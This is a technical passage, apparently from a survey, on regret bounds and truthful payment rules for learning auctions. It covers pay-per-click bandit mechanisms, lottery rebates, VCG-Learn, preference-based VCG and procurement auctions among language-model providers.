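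For k advertisers, the lower bound on regret is of order v_max·k^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so the explore-first mechanism is optimal among separated mechanisms up to logarithmic factors. The bound establishes how fast regret must grow, but it is small in absolute terms. With the constants in the proof and the best choice of ε, it is only about 500·v_max for two advertisers over a million rounds.

The difference from ordinary bandits is even larger when the best advertisement has a fixed lead, because UCB1's regret is then logarithmic. Babaioff and colleagues prove that if a separated mechanism has worst-case regret of at most order T^γ, with γ below 1, its regret with a fixed lead grows at least like T^λ for every λ below 2(1 − γ). A mechanism with the optimal worst case, γ = 2/3, therefore has regret of nearly order T^(2/3) even on easy problems. The Δ-UCB mechanism of the previous section can achieve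 logarithmic regret when the lead exceeds Δ because its worst-case regret is proportional to T, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### The same rate for revenue

Devanur and Kakade compare the planner's revenue with that of a second-price auction run with known click rates. Their benchmark for each round is the second-highest product of click rate and bid, because even a planner who knew the rates could not expect to collect the highest product in a truthful auction. They prove that the best achievable loss over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. This exceeds the usual T^(1/2) bandit loss by a factor of T^(1/6), or 10 for a million rounds, which they call the "price of truthfulness".

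The proof separates the rounds an advertiser can win by bidding high enough from those it cannot. In a round the advertiser can win, the rival's click must not affect later allocations. Truthful pricing requires the other rounds to be free, so the planner earns no revenue from the rounds it learns from.

Mistakes about click rates also reduce revenue, even when they hardly affect welfare. Suppose users always click advertisement 1, whose clicks are worth 0.51, and click advertisement 2 on 51 percent of displays, with each click worth 1, so both are worth 0.51 per display. If the planner estimates advertisement 2's click rate at 0.50, advertiser 1 wins and pays 0.50. If it estimates 0.52, advertiser 2 wins and pays 0.51/0.52 per click, again about 0.50 per display. An error of 0.01 in either direction reduces revenue by about 0.01 per round, and reducing the typical error to that size takes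 about 2,500 free displays.

Devanur and Kakade give two proofs. The shorter one uses the higher of the two values as its benchmark, but their definition uses the second-highest, so the proof bounds the loss of welfare instead. The longer proof sets the two values equal, as in the example, avoiding this mismatch. It also shows that the rate stays the same even if the mechanism is allowed to fail to be truthful with a small constant probability.

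### Why random choice alone does not help

Several other relaxations leave the rate unchanged. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove a T^(2/3) lower bound for two advertisers even if the rule may depend on the currency unit, provided that v_max is large enough. The rate also stays the same if the planner randomly selects one of many deterministic mechanisms, each truthful and separated, because the proof's hard cases force regret of that order on average for any such mixture.

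A mechanism can achieve lower regret if it is truthful only on average, over either its own coin flips or the clicks. In the first version of this, by Babaioff and colleagues, the average is over the clicks. Expected payments are polynomials in the unknown click rates, and the planner can use observed clicks to set charges with the correct expected value. But with k advertisers and T rounds, a single charge could be as large as the bid times (4k)^T. For two advertisers and a million rounds, that multiplier has more than 900,000 digits.

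### Payments by lottery

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins replaced this construction with a far more practical one. To price a bid, the planner needs to know what would have happened at lower bids, so it occasionally lowers a bid at random and observes the result. Let q be a small probability chosen in advance. For any monotone allocation rule and positive values, the mechanism works like this:

1. Each advertiser i submits a bid b_i.
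2. Independently for each advertiser, the planner keeps the bid with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it draws γ uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiplies the bid by γ^(1/(1−q)).
3. The planner runs the allocation rule once, using the resulting bids.
4. Every advertiser pays its original bid times its clicks. If the planner lowered its bid, it also gets a rebate of that same amount divided by q.

The payment formula subtracts the area under the curve of clicks at lower bids, and the rebate estimates that area. The area equals b_i times the average height of the curve between 0 and b_i, and a random lower bid samples the height at one point. Since the planner takes this sample with probability q, dividing the rebate by q makes its expected value equal to the area.

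The lottery itself changes the curve, because an advertiser who had submitted a lower bid would have faced the lottery too. The planner must therefore treat each randomly drawn bid as if the advertiser had submitted it, keeping it with probability 1 − q and otherwise drawing a still lower one. The exponent 1/(1−q) lets the planner replace this chain of draws with a single draw.

In the two-round example from the previous section, advertiser 1 values a click at 1.2, bids that amount against advertiser 2's bid of 1, and gets two clicks. The correct payment is 2.0 if the user would have clicked advertisement 2 in the first round and 1.5 otherwise, but the planner never showed that advertisement. Here q is 0.1, and advertiser 2's bid is left unchanged for simplicity.

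With probability 0.9, the planner keeps the bid and advertiser 1 pays 2.4 for its two clicks, which is exactly what they are worth to it. With probability 0.1, the planner lowers the bid. In about 15 percent of these cases, the new bid is still above 1, so advertiser 1 again gets two clicks. It owes 2.4 and receives a rebate of 24, for a net cash gain of 21.6. In the rest, advertisement 2 appears first and the planner learns whether the user clicks it. If the user does, advertiser 1 gets no clicks and neither pays nor receives anything. If the user does not, advertiser 1 wins the second round when its new bid is between 0.5 and 1, as it is in 39 percent of all cases with a lowered bid. It then owes 1.2 and receives a rebate of 12.

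The expected payment is 1.83 if the user would have clicked advertisement 2 and 1.41 if not. These are the exact truthful payments for an allocation that includes the lottery. With q = 0.01, they are 1.98 and 1.49, close to the original 2.0 and 1.5. The planner never has to know whether the user would have clicked advertisement 2. If the user would have ignored it, advertiser 1 has an expected profit of 0.84 from bidding honestly and 0.65 from bidding 0.9, the bid that was profitable when the planner guessed wrong.

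### What √T regret costs the bidders

An honest advertiser never pays more than its clicks are worth to it, regardless of the mechanism's coin flips or the users' behavior. The lottery lowers welfare by at most q·k·T·v_max, so setting q = 1/T limits the total loss to k·v_max. Any suitably monotone bandit algorithm can therefore be turned into a truthful mechanism with almost the same regret.

The drawback is that payments vary widely. With q = 1/T, an advertiser who bids 1 per click and gets 100,000 clicks in a million rounds almost always pays 100,000. About once in a million such auctions, the planner lowers the bid, and the advertiser may then receive nearly 100 billion. For a fixed number of advertisers, the larger q = 1/√T also preserves the √T regret rate. The planner then lowers the bid about once in a thousand auctions, and the payout can still reach about 100 million.

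Babaioff and colleagues suggest that a planner who runs many independent auctions can absorb the variation. The advertiser must also care only about averages, which is a strong assumption here. An advertiser that ignores a one-in-a-thousand rebate faces an auction in which winners pay their own bids, so its best response is to bid less than its value. A better lottery cannot remove the problem in general, because Wilkens and Sivan proved in *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) that no method of this type has a smaller worst-case variance for the same worst-case loss of performance. Their worst case ranges over all monotone allocation rules, so a method designed for one particular rule might still do better.

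The choice of bandit algorithm determines whether truthfulness holds for every click pattern or only on average over clicks. UCB1, with a minor change, is monotone on average over clicks, but not for every click pattern. Suppose there are two rounds, and users would ignore both advertisements in the first and click either in the second. An advertiser may do better to bid low, lose the first round and win the second. UCB1 with the lottery has regret of order √(kT log T), but an advertiser who could see the clicks in advance might want to lie.

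For the stronger guarantee, Babaioff and colleagues designed an allocation rule called NewCB. The advertisers take turns, and the planner permanently drops one when the upper bound on its value per display falls below another's lower bound. A dropped advertiser's turns go to the first remaining one in a fixed order. The planner ignores clicks from these extra displays, so the evidence about each remaining advertiser is the same whatever anyone bid. A higher bid can only keep its owner in longer and push rivals out sooner, so the rule is monotone for every click pattern. With the lottery, NewCB is truthful on average over the planner's coins alone, and its regret is again of order √(kT log T). Deterministic mechanisms fail to reach √T because they lack the information to compute the prices. Monotonicity is not the obstacle, since NewCB itself is deterministic.

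### Advertisers with several advertisements

When an advertiser has several advertisements and values a click on each differently, its private information is a list of numbers, and "bidding higher" no longer has a single meaning. Rochet showed in 1987 that payments that make truthful bidding optimal exist exactly when the allocation rule is cycle-monotone. This condition applies to every list of possible bids by one agent. If we add up what each bid's outcome is worth according to that bid, the total must not increase when we instead pair each bid with the next one's outcome, and the last bid with the first one's.

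For example, suppose one type of advertiser values a click on advertisement A at 2 and a click on B at 1, and another type has the opposite values. If the rule gives the first type ten clicks on B and the second ten clicks on A, the total value is 20, but swapping the outcomes would raise it to 40. To stop the first type from posing as the second, the planner would have to charge at least 10 more for the clicks on A than for the clicks on B. Stopping the opposite lie would require charging at least 10 more for the clicks on B, so no prices can prevent both lies.

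The lottery extends easily to such rules. The planner multiplies an agent's whole list of values by one random factor, which reduces the problem to the single-number case. The guarantees are the same, including the large rebates. One later application sped up payment calculations in a system for allocating batch jobs in the cloud.

A cycle-monotone rule that learns is much harder to find. *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) shows that if truthfulness must hold for every click pattern, the allocation essentially cannot depend on the bids at all. With a single advertiser, the planner can then do no better than pick one of the advertiser's ads at random. The usual alternatives also fail. VCG needs the allocation with the highest expected value, which the planner cannot identify without the click rates. A menu of prices does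 not work because advertisers cannot value a bundle of displays and the planner cannot promise a bundle of clicks.

If truthfulness only has to hold on average over clicks, Babaioff and colleagues can do better than random choice for one advertiser whose advertisements differ enough in value per display. They call this a small step, which is fair because one advertiser choosing among its own advertisements is about the simplest case.

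### Freezing the prices but not the choices

Another approach keeps payments moderate and lets agents gain a little by lying. In July 2026, Chen, Feng and Zhao proposed such a mechanism for repeated purchasing in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*. For example, an electricity operator may pay customers to cut their demand, and the value of a cut depends on the weather and the load. Each of n producers knows its own cost, between 0 and 1, and names an asking price once. In each round, the buyer sees which of g contexts applies and picks a producer or buys nothing. It learns only the chosen producer's value in that context. Regret is the lost surplus, where surplus is value minus cost.

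For the first M rounds, the frozen-payment UCB mechanism chooses producers without regard to their asks and pays each chosen producer 1. It uses these observations to estimate every producer's value in every context, then freezes those estimates for setting prices. In later rounds, it picks the producer with the highest upper confidence bound on value minus ask, if that difference is positive, and keeps learning from the results. It pays the chosen producer the highest ask at which that producer would still have been the best choice under the frozen estimates. If the chosen producer's frozen value is 0.9 and the best rival has a frozen value of 0.7 and asks 0.3, the price is 0.9 − (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5.

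A producer's price does not depend directly on its own ask, but the ask affects when the producer is chosen and what the buyer learns, so the mechanism is only approximately truthful. If producers ask honestly, regret is of order M + √(ngT) up to logarithmic factors, which stays at the UCB rate if M is about √(ngT).

The bound on lying needs a margin ρ. In every context, the best option under an honest ask, which may be to buy nothing, must lead the next best by at least ρ. Ignoring logarithms, a lie then gains at most order

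ng/ρ² + T·√(ng/M)

over all T rounds. For a fixed number of producers and contexts and M of order √T, this is T^(3/4) in total, or T^(−1/4) per round, as long as ρ is at least of order T^(−3/8). Over a million rounds that is about 0.03 per round before constants, which is not negligible when costs lie between 0 and 1.

The proof bounds a producer's earnings without tracking how a lie alters the learning. However a producer gets chosen, it earns at most what an honest producer would earn under perfect information, plus the error in the frozen price. An honest producer earns at least the same perfect-information amount minus that error, except in rounds where the UCB rule chooses wrongly. The margin limits these rounds to about ng/ρ². An honest producer can still lose money in some rounds, because the UCB rule may choose it when the frozen price is below its cost.

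Chen and colleagues also prove that no mechanism with frozen prices can do fundamentally better. Consider a single producer of unknown value. After M observations the frozen price is typically wrong by about 1/√M. If it is too low, a producer whose cost is just below its value would lose money by selling, so the buyer must either impose that loss or forgo a worthwhile purchase. If the price is too high, a producer whose cost is just above its value would like to sell and can do so by claiming the lower cost. The buyer can prevent this only by refusing producers who really have that lower cost. Adding the cost of the first M rounds, the gain from lying plus a constant times regret is at least of order

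M + (T − M)/√M.

This is smallest when M is about T^(2/3), where it also equals T^(2/3). If regret is of order √T, the gain from lying must be of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms. The bound applies to the gain available to a producer who sees the exploration results before choosing its ask, a case the upper bound above also covers. At M = T^(2/3), a version that freezes the allocation estimates along with the prices is exactly truthful and has regret of the same order.

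The same paper questions the truthfulness proof for Patra and colleagues' language-model auction. That proof treats value estimates as independent of the bids, although the bids help determine which providers the auction explores. The auction may still be approximately truthful, but the published proof does not show that it is exactly truthful.

In simulations with three producers and three contexts, Chen and colleagues compared frozen-payment UCB with explore-then-commit. They also searched a grid of asks for strategic behaviour, using information about each simulated run that real producers would not have. The table gives the average regret.

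| Rounds | Frozen-payment UCB, honest asks | Frozen-payment UCB, strategic asks | Explore-then-commit, honest asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 502 | 3,289 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

Strategic asks reduced total surplus most in the shorter runs, where the frozen prices were based on about 25 to 35 observations per producer and context. Those two averages are very uncertain, with standard errors of 324 and 226. The figures measure only the effect on total surplus, not how much a producer gained by lying.

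The comparison favours frozen-payment UCB because the test case is easy, with the best producer leading by at least 0.25 in every context. Explore-then-commit spends about 20,800 of the million rounds exploring, at an average loss of 0.25 each, which accounts for almost all of its regret. With 1,000 exploration rounds, as many as frozen-payment UCB uses, it would almost certainly still find the best producer in each context. It would then lose about 250, less than half as much as frozen-payment UCB, and remain exactly truthful. However, the buyer would have to know beforehand that the leads were large to choose so short a phase safely.

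## Payments when agents learn their own values

Unlike advertisers, the teams that share machines cannot bid before the first round, because they learn what a machine is worth only by using it. In Kandasamy and colleagues' mechanism, the planner estimates values from the rewards that agents report after each round and uses these estimates to imitate the VCG mechanism.

### VCG prices for three teams

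Suppose three teams want a fast machine and a slow one. Each machine can serve one team a day, and running it costs nothing. The teams' average daily rewards are:

| | Fast machine | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Team 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Team 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The best assignment gives team 1 the fast machine and team 2 the slow one, for a total of 1.5. VCG charges each team the loss that its presence causes the others. Without team 1, the planner would give the fast machine to team 3 and leave team 2 on the slow one, for a total of 1.2. With team 1 present, those two teams get only 0.6 between them, so team 1 pays 0.6 and keeps 0.3. Without team 2, teams 1 and 3 would together get 1.2 instead of 0.9, so team 2 pays 0.3 and also keeps 0.3. Team 3 pays nothing because its presence doesn't reduce what the other teams get.

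In general, let V₋ᵢ(ω) be the total reported value of outcome ω to everyone except agent i, including the seller, whose value may be a negative number that represents costs. If the planner chooses ω*, agent i pays

p_i = max over ω of V₋ᵢ(ω) − V₋ᵢ(ω*).

The agent's utility is then its own value for ω* plus V₋ᵢ(ω*), minus a maximum that its report cannot change. The agent therefore wants the planner to maximize the sum of the agent's true value and the others' reported values, which the planner does if the agent reports honestly. The argument requires the planner to find the exact optimum; a later section covers planners that can only approximate it.

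Each positive price in the example equals one of team 3's values, which are 0.6 for the fast machine and 0.3 for the slow one. But the best assignment gives team 3 neither machine, so a planner who has to learn these values must sometimes give team 3 a machine that another team would use better.

### Why prices cost T^(2/3) even when everyone is honest

Kandasamy and colleagues compare each party's result over T rounds with what it would get from VCG if all values were known. Welfare regret is the total value lost by choosing worse outcomes. An agent's regret is its VCG utility minus the utility it actually gets, and the seller's regret is defined the same way. Payments only move money between the parties, so welfare regret equals the seller's regret plus the sum of the agents' regrets.

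For a given welfare regret, the agents lose whatever the seller gains. Kandasamy and colleagues note that a seller can keep its own regret small by demanding large payments. They therefore judge a mechanism by its VCG regret, the largest of three quantities: the welfare regret multiplied by the number of agents, the agents' total regret, and the seller's regret.

In the example, suppose the planner knows everything except what team 3 would get from the fast machine. Each trial lowers welfare by 0.3. After N trials, the estimate is typically wrong by an amount of order 1/√N, and team 1's price is wrong by the same amount in every later round. Team 1 loses if the price is too high, and the seller loses if it is too low. As in explore-then-commit, the welfare lost in trials and the total pricing error are about the same size when N is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, 10,000 trials would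 lower welfare by 3,000. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the pricing error would be around 0.005 per round, or 5,000 in total.

With honest reports, a UCB rule would have much lower welfare regret, because it would soon stop giving team 3 the fast machine. But then it would never learn an accurate price.

Kandasamy and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and at least 128n rounds, there is a problem with expected VCG regret of at least

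(n − 1)^(4/3)·T^(2/3)/50,

even if all agents are honest. For three agents and a million rounds this is about 500. Their proof constructs two problems that are hard to tell apart but have different VCG prices. The pay-per-click lower bound has the same exponent but a different cause, since it comes from requiring truthfulness. Here the cause is the difficulty of estimating prices, and the theorem leaves open whether welfare regret alone could be smaller.

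The rate does not apply to every mechanism that must learn about its agents. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) considers a principal who pays for truthful reports without knowing the agents' beliefs. The mechanism lowers its payments as it learns those beliefs, while keeping reports truthful with high probability. Its regret for N agents is of order N√T up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate in that setting.

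### How VCG-Learn works

Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm, VCG-Learn, alternates between exploring and using what it has learned. It does not need to know T in advance. Let K be the number of rounds needed for every agent to try every allocation. In the example K is 3, because in three rounds each team can use both machines and sit out once. VCG-Learn runs in brackets, numbered q = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

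1. For K rounds, the planner gives every agent every allocation at least once, free of charge, and collects reports.
2. For the next (5/6)·K·√q rounds, rounded down, the planner chooses the outcome with the highest total upper confidence bound and charges estimated VCG prices.
3. The next bracket begins with another K free rounds.

After q brackets, the error of each estimate is of order 1/√q. The planner then relies on the estimates for a number of rounds proportional to √q, so the regret from these errors is about the same in every bracket, as is the regret from the K free rounds. Total regret is therefore proportional to the number of brackets, which grows like T^(2/3). With three teams, a million rounds contain about 7,000 brackets and 21,000 free rounds.

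The planner uses only reports from free rounds under the explore-then-commit setting (ETC) and all reports under the optimistic setting (OPT). Another setting determines who bears the uncertainty about prices. An agent's VCG price is the value the other agents could have had minus the value they actually get. To favour the seller, the planner uses upper confidence bounds for the first value and lower bounds for the second. To favour the agents, it does the opposite.

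The effect on prices can be large. For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm's confidence radius after a million rounds is about 0.05 for values learned only in free rounds. Under OPT, the radius is below 0.005 for team 1 on the fast machine and team 2 on the slow one, because the planner sees the results of that assignment almost every day. The table shows the prices, assuming that the observed averages equal the true values and that these radii are exactly 0.05 and 0.005.

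| Prices | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact VCG | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| ETC, favouring seller | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| ETC, favouring agents | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| OPT, favouring seller | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| OPT, favouring agents | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.76 |

Team 3 gets no machine in any of these cases, but it still has to pay when prices favour the seller, and the seller pays it when prices favour the agents. Kandasamy and colleagues point out that negative prices violate a property that mechanism designers usually want.

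The choice of prices also shifts the regret bounds between the seller and the agents. With ETC and seller-favouring prices, the seller's regret is at most of order V_max·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V_max is the highest possible total welfare, and each agent's regret is at most of order n·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With agent-favouring prices, each agent's bound falls to K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), while the seller's rises to n²·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), because there are n prices and each depends on estimates for up to n − 1 agents. The choice of prices does not affect welfare regret, which is at most of order n·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) under ETC. Under OPT, the part of welfare regret due to estimation errors falls to order √T, but the free rounds still add regret of order T^(2/3).

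### What honest agents can count on

Under ETC, VCG-Learn is asymptotically truthful whatever the other agents do. If an agent switches from honesty to any other reporting strategy, however elaborate, its expected total utility rises by at most

10σ·√(log(|S|·T))·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + 4,

where |S| is the number of allocations and σ measures the noise in rewards (0.5 is always enough for rewards between 0 and 1).

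During free rounds, reports do not affect what anyone receives. In the other rounds, VCG prices make honesty optimal up to the planner's error in estimating the agent's own values. Errors about other agents' values may make the price unfair, but under ETC an agent cannot change those errors by lying, which is why the bound does not contain n. An agent that already knows its values can submit them as a bid before the first round. This removes the planner's error about them and makes ETC exactly truthful for that agent.

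The guarantee is weak over short horizons. With the three teams and a million rounds, it allows a gain of about 0.28 per round, almost as much as team 1 earns under exact VCG. After a billion rounds, the bound falls to about 0.03. These are upper bounds, so the real gain may be much smaller.

Under OPT, a lie can change which outcomes the planner tries and so what it learns about everyone. The bound for OPT is larger by a factor of about 6n + 2, or 20 for three agents, and it requires every other agent to be stationary, meaning that the agent's reports for any given allocation always come from the same distribution. An agent that doubles every reward is stationary, but one that adjusts its lies to past prices is not. Honest agents are stationary, so the guarantee still makes honesty an approximate equilibrium. Kandasamy and colleagues recommend OPT mainly where they do not expect agents to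 be very strategic.

Asymptotic individual rationality means that an honest agent's expected utility per round is at least zero in the limit, whatever the others report, but its total loss can keep growing. Under ETC, the bound on this loss is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) if prices favour the agents and n times that if they favour the seller. Under OPT, the corresponding orders are √(|S|·T) and n·√(|S|·T). In the example with ETC and seller-favouring prices, team 3 would lose well over 200,000 in the first million rounds, and if it could leave, it would be unlikely to stay until its average loss vanished.

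Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten agents who competed for one item over 3,000 rounds, with average values from 0.2 to 0.9 and a lot of noise. OPT had lower regret than ETC in every comparison. Nine of the agents had negative regret, because they would have received nothing under exact VCG but got the item for free during exploration. They measured regret but did not test how much agents could gain by lying.

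### Comparisons instead of numbers

VCG-Learn requires agents to report rewards as numbers. An application can measure its own performance, but a household that turns down its heating may not be able to put a price on the discomfort. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) instead have the planner ask an agent which of two allocations it prefers. In their main example, a grid operator needs to cut total electricity use by a fixed amount and wants to divide the cut among households at the lowest total cost.

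They assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which an agent prefers allocation a to allocation b with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))),

where u is its payment minus its cost. If the payments are equal and a costs one dollar less, the household chooses a about 73 percent of the time. The planner can therefore infer the size of a cost difference from how often the household prefers one option. This requires knowing how consistent the household is. A household that is twice as consistent would choose a 88 percent of the time, and a planner who did not know this would infer a difference of two dollars.

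Each agent's cost must be a weighted sum of d known features of the allocation, with unknown weights. The planner chooses its questions by D-optimal design, a statistical method that makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible for a given number of answers. It can repeat comparisons, but it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different ones, even if there are infinitely many possible allocations, whereas VCG-Learn has to try every allocation.

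The planner then calculates VCG payments from the estimated costs. Here the money flows to the agents, and each household should receive the amount by which its participation lowers the cost to the others. (The printed formula also considers allocations that place the whole burden on the household in question, which would make every payment zero or negative. To ensure that households do not lose money, the planner has to leave that household out of the comparison.)

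If the planner asks each agent K questions and then allocates once, the most an agent can gain by lying is, with high probability, of order d/√K up to logarithmic factors. An honest agent's loss has the same bound. In the repeated version, the planner alternates exploration and exploitation on VCG-Learn's schedule. Over T rounds, the gain from lying is of order d·T^(2/3), and welfare regret for N agents is of order N·d·T^(2/3).

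During exploration, the planner pays the agent 2·c_max for each pair of allocations it asks about, where c_max is the highest possible cost of one allocation. This payment covers the cost of both allocations and does not depend on the answer, so it cannot influence which one the agent prefers. The guarantee that honest agents do not lose in the long run also requires an allocation that costs the agent nothing, because comparisons reveal only differences in cost and the planner could not detect a fixed cost of taking part.

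In simulations with synthetic household costs, Landolt and colleagues had one household answer as if its cost parameters were 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower than their true values, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 dollars per squared kilowatt-hour. After 1,000 questions, overstating costs by 0.2 raised the household's utility by up to 0.22 when the planner paid the estimated cost. Under VCG, none of the four misreports raised it by more than 0.03. The test covered only these constant biases, and a real household is unlikely to answer 1,000 questions.

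Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *No Bidding, No Regret*, ask for even less information. In their auction for made-to-order digital goods, such as AI-generated pictures, a customer receives the product and then says only whether it was worth more than a certain amount. In most rounds, the planner serves the customer with the highest estimated value, charges the second-highest estimate and asks whether the product was worth that price. In the remaining rounds, it serves a random customer for free and asks about a random amount between 0 and 1.

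The share of yes answers to uniformly random amounts estimates a customer's average value. For example, a customer whose product is always worth 0.7 will answer yes to about 70 percent of the amounts. The estimate works for any distribution of values u between 0 and 1, because the mean of u equals the probability that u is at least c, averaged over amounts c from 0 to 1. Only the free rounds provide these uniformly random amounts.

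If the other customers are honest, a customer can gain at most six times the total estimation error by lying. This total is the sum over all rounds of the largest expected error in any customer's estimated value, where the estimates come from honest answers in free rounds. In the version with linear regression, the chance that round t is free falls roughly as t^(−1/3), and regret over T rounds in both welfare and revenue is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Honest customers gain more from the free products than they lose by being overcharged. However, Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that people could open extra accounts to collect more free products.

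Robertson and Koyejo's experiment reverses the auction and assigns toxic Wikipedia comments to the workers who would mind them least. Each of ten simulated workers was sensitive to one kind of toxicity and lost one unit of utility on seeing it. Over 5,000 rounds, the mechanism caused far less harm than random assignment and did about as well as one in which workers reported exact numbers. They invented the workers' sensitivities, and they note that the mechanism does not address the wider problems of such work.

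### When allocations change the future

In all these models, today's allocation affects what the planner knows tomorrow but not what it can do. But when a ride-hailing platform sends a car across town, it changes which passengers it can serve next. VCG prices still have the same form, but each outcome is now a policy, a rule that specifies what to do in every situation. To price agent i's participation, the planner needs to know how well the others would do under the best policy without agent i, but it never runs that policy.

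Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, study episodes of fixed length that always start from the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on policies that seem good for the whole group, so it collects little evidence about policies that would be best if one agent were left out. Lyu and colleagues instead begin with about T^(2/3) episodes of reward-free exploration. The planner chooses actions that lead to the situations it knows least about, regardless of reward, and records all the rewards that agents report. It can then estimate the value of any policy for any subset of agents.

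The resulting mechanism is asymptotically truthful, and its regret is of order T^(2/3) in welfare and for every party. As in VCG-Learn, the planner can choose prices that favour the seller or the agents. A lower bound with the same dependence on T again holds when agents are honest. The main assumption is that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The theorem gives a factor of d^(2/3) in the regret bound, but the proof sketch gives d^(3/2), which is much larger when d is large.

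*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) considers a market that never resets to a fixed starting point, as real markets rarely do. An agent who misreports can push such a market into a bad state that may last for many rounds. The market also needs time to settle after each change of policy, and prices mean little until it does. The planner therefore keeps each policy for a stretch of rounds, with later stretches lasting longer, and collects payments only after the market has settled. It also takes every action with at least a small probability δ, so that it keeps learning about policies it is not using.

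This permanent exploration reduces welfare by up to ε per agent and round, and regret is of order εT + δ^(−1/3)·T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and market size. Leon and Etesami state that choosing ε of order T^(−1/3) yields a T^(2/3) rate. But a smaller ε generally requires a smaller δ, which increases the second term. If δ is proportional to ε, the best choice is ε of order T^(−1/4), and the bound becomes T^(3/4).

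The guarantees also depend on strong conditions. Whatever the planner does, the market must have at least a fixed positive probability of moving from any state to any other in a single round. Truthfulness holds only asymptotically and only if the other bidders are stationary.

### Language-model providers who learn their own costs

In the procurement auctions of the previous section, sellers knew their costs. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, drop this assumption for companies that run large language models. The cost of answering a query depends on the task, because a model may need many more tokens for some kinds of questions than for others. A provider learns its average cost for a user's task only by answering such queries. Meanwhile, the platform grades each answer and learns which providers meet the user's quality threshold.

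Unlike the agents in VCG-Learn, providers do not report each result. They submit a new bid before every query, and truthful bidding means bidding the average cost they have observed so far. After one query for each provider, the platform works like this:

1. It drops any provider whose upper confidence bound on quality is below the threshold.
2. If a remaining provider has served fewer than k·(t/N)^α queries by round t, where N is the number of providers and k and α are parameters, the platform picks such a provider at random. It pays that provider c_max, the highest possible cost of a query.
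3. Otherwise, it subtracts a bonus from each bid, which is larger for providers with less experience, and picks the lowest result.
4. The winner receives the highest bid with which it would still have won, up to c_max.

Suppose one provider bids 0.30 with a bonus of 0.02, and its only rival bids 0.40 with a bonus of 0.05. Their scores are 0.28 and 0.35, so the first provider wins and receives 0.37. Its own bid does not affect this price. The rival's bonus lowers the price, so a lack of data about the runner-up benefits the buyer, much as it raised the seller's revenue in the UCB auction of Feng and colleagues.

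A provider might still want to bid below its estimated cost to gain experience or influence later rounds. Rontogiannis and colleagues rule this out by assuming that providers do not know how many queries will follow and judge each strategy by its worst case. In the worst case the current query is the last, and bidding the estimated cost is optimal in a single second-price auction. This is a very cautious way for a company to bid in a market that it expects to last. But Rontogiannis and colleagues also show that if providers know the number of queries, one that departs from this strategy while the others follow it gains, with high probability, only a vanishing amount per query.

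When everyone bids this way, the share of queries not sent to the cheapest qualified provider tends to zero, and the average price approaches the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers. The average pricing error shrinks fastest when α is 2/3, at a rate of T^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors. This is the same balance as in VCG-Learn, because the price depends on a runner-up that the platform must keep paying to try out. Here the runner-up also needs those trials to learn its own cost.

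Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the platform with recorded answers from Llama and Qwen models to school math problems (GSM8K) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each run had 70,000 queries. They estimated providers' costs by dividing listed token prices by 1.25, and the simulated providers always bid these estimates. By the end, the platform sent at least 96 percent of queries to the cheapest qualified provider.

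Users did not always save money. On the science questions, where the two qualified providers had similar costs, the average payment near the end was 10 percent below the best provider's listed price. On the mathematics problems, the runner-up was much more expensive, and users paid 51 percent more than the listed price. Both figures include the cost of exploration, which users pay in full. The platform needed about 11,000 science queries to exclude one model whose accuracy was only 3.7 percentage points below the threshold.

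## What a shared prior makes possible

VCG-Learn needs repeated trials of the runners-up to set its prices. A planner who starts with a prior can instead calculate the expected reward of an untried allocation and use that value in the price. In the 2000s, economists and computer scientists used this idea to design mechanisms for agents who stay for many rounds and learn as they participate.

In the usual model, each agent privately observes its own rewards and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In every round, each agent reports its current belief, then the planner chooses an allocation and collects payments. A reward t rounds ahead counts for δ^t of its value, with δ below 1. Everyone knows the prior, and one agent's information doesn't help predict another's.

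### Truthful at the start, or at every date

Let U_i(R) be agent i's expected total utility, discounted to the start, when it follows reporting strategy R and all the others are honest. A strategy is any rule that turns what the agent has seen so far, including past reports and allocations, into its next report. Let H be the honest strategy. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if

U_i(H) ≥ U_i(R) for every agent i and every strategy R.

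Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2013), in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual-Pivot Mechanism*, state this alongside a stronger condition from Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*. Let h be everything agent i has seen up to some date, and θ the current information of all the others. Counting only utility still to come, the mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible if

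U_i(H | h, θ) ≥ U_i(R | h, θ) for every agent i, strategy R, date, history h and θ.

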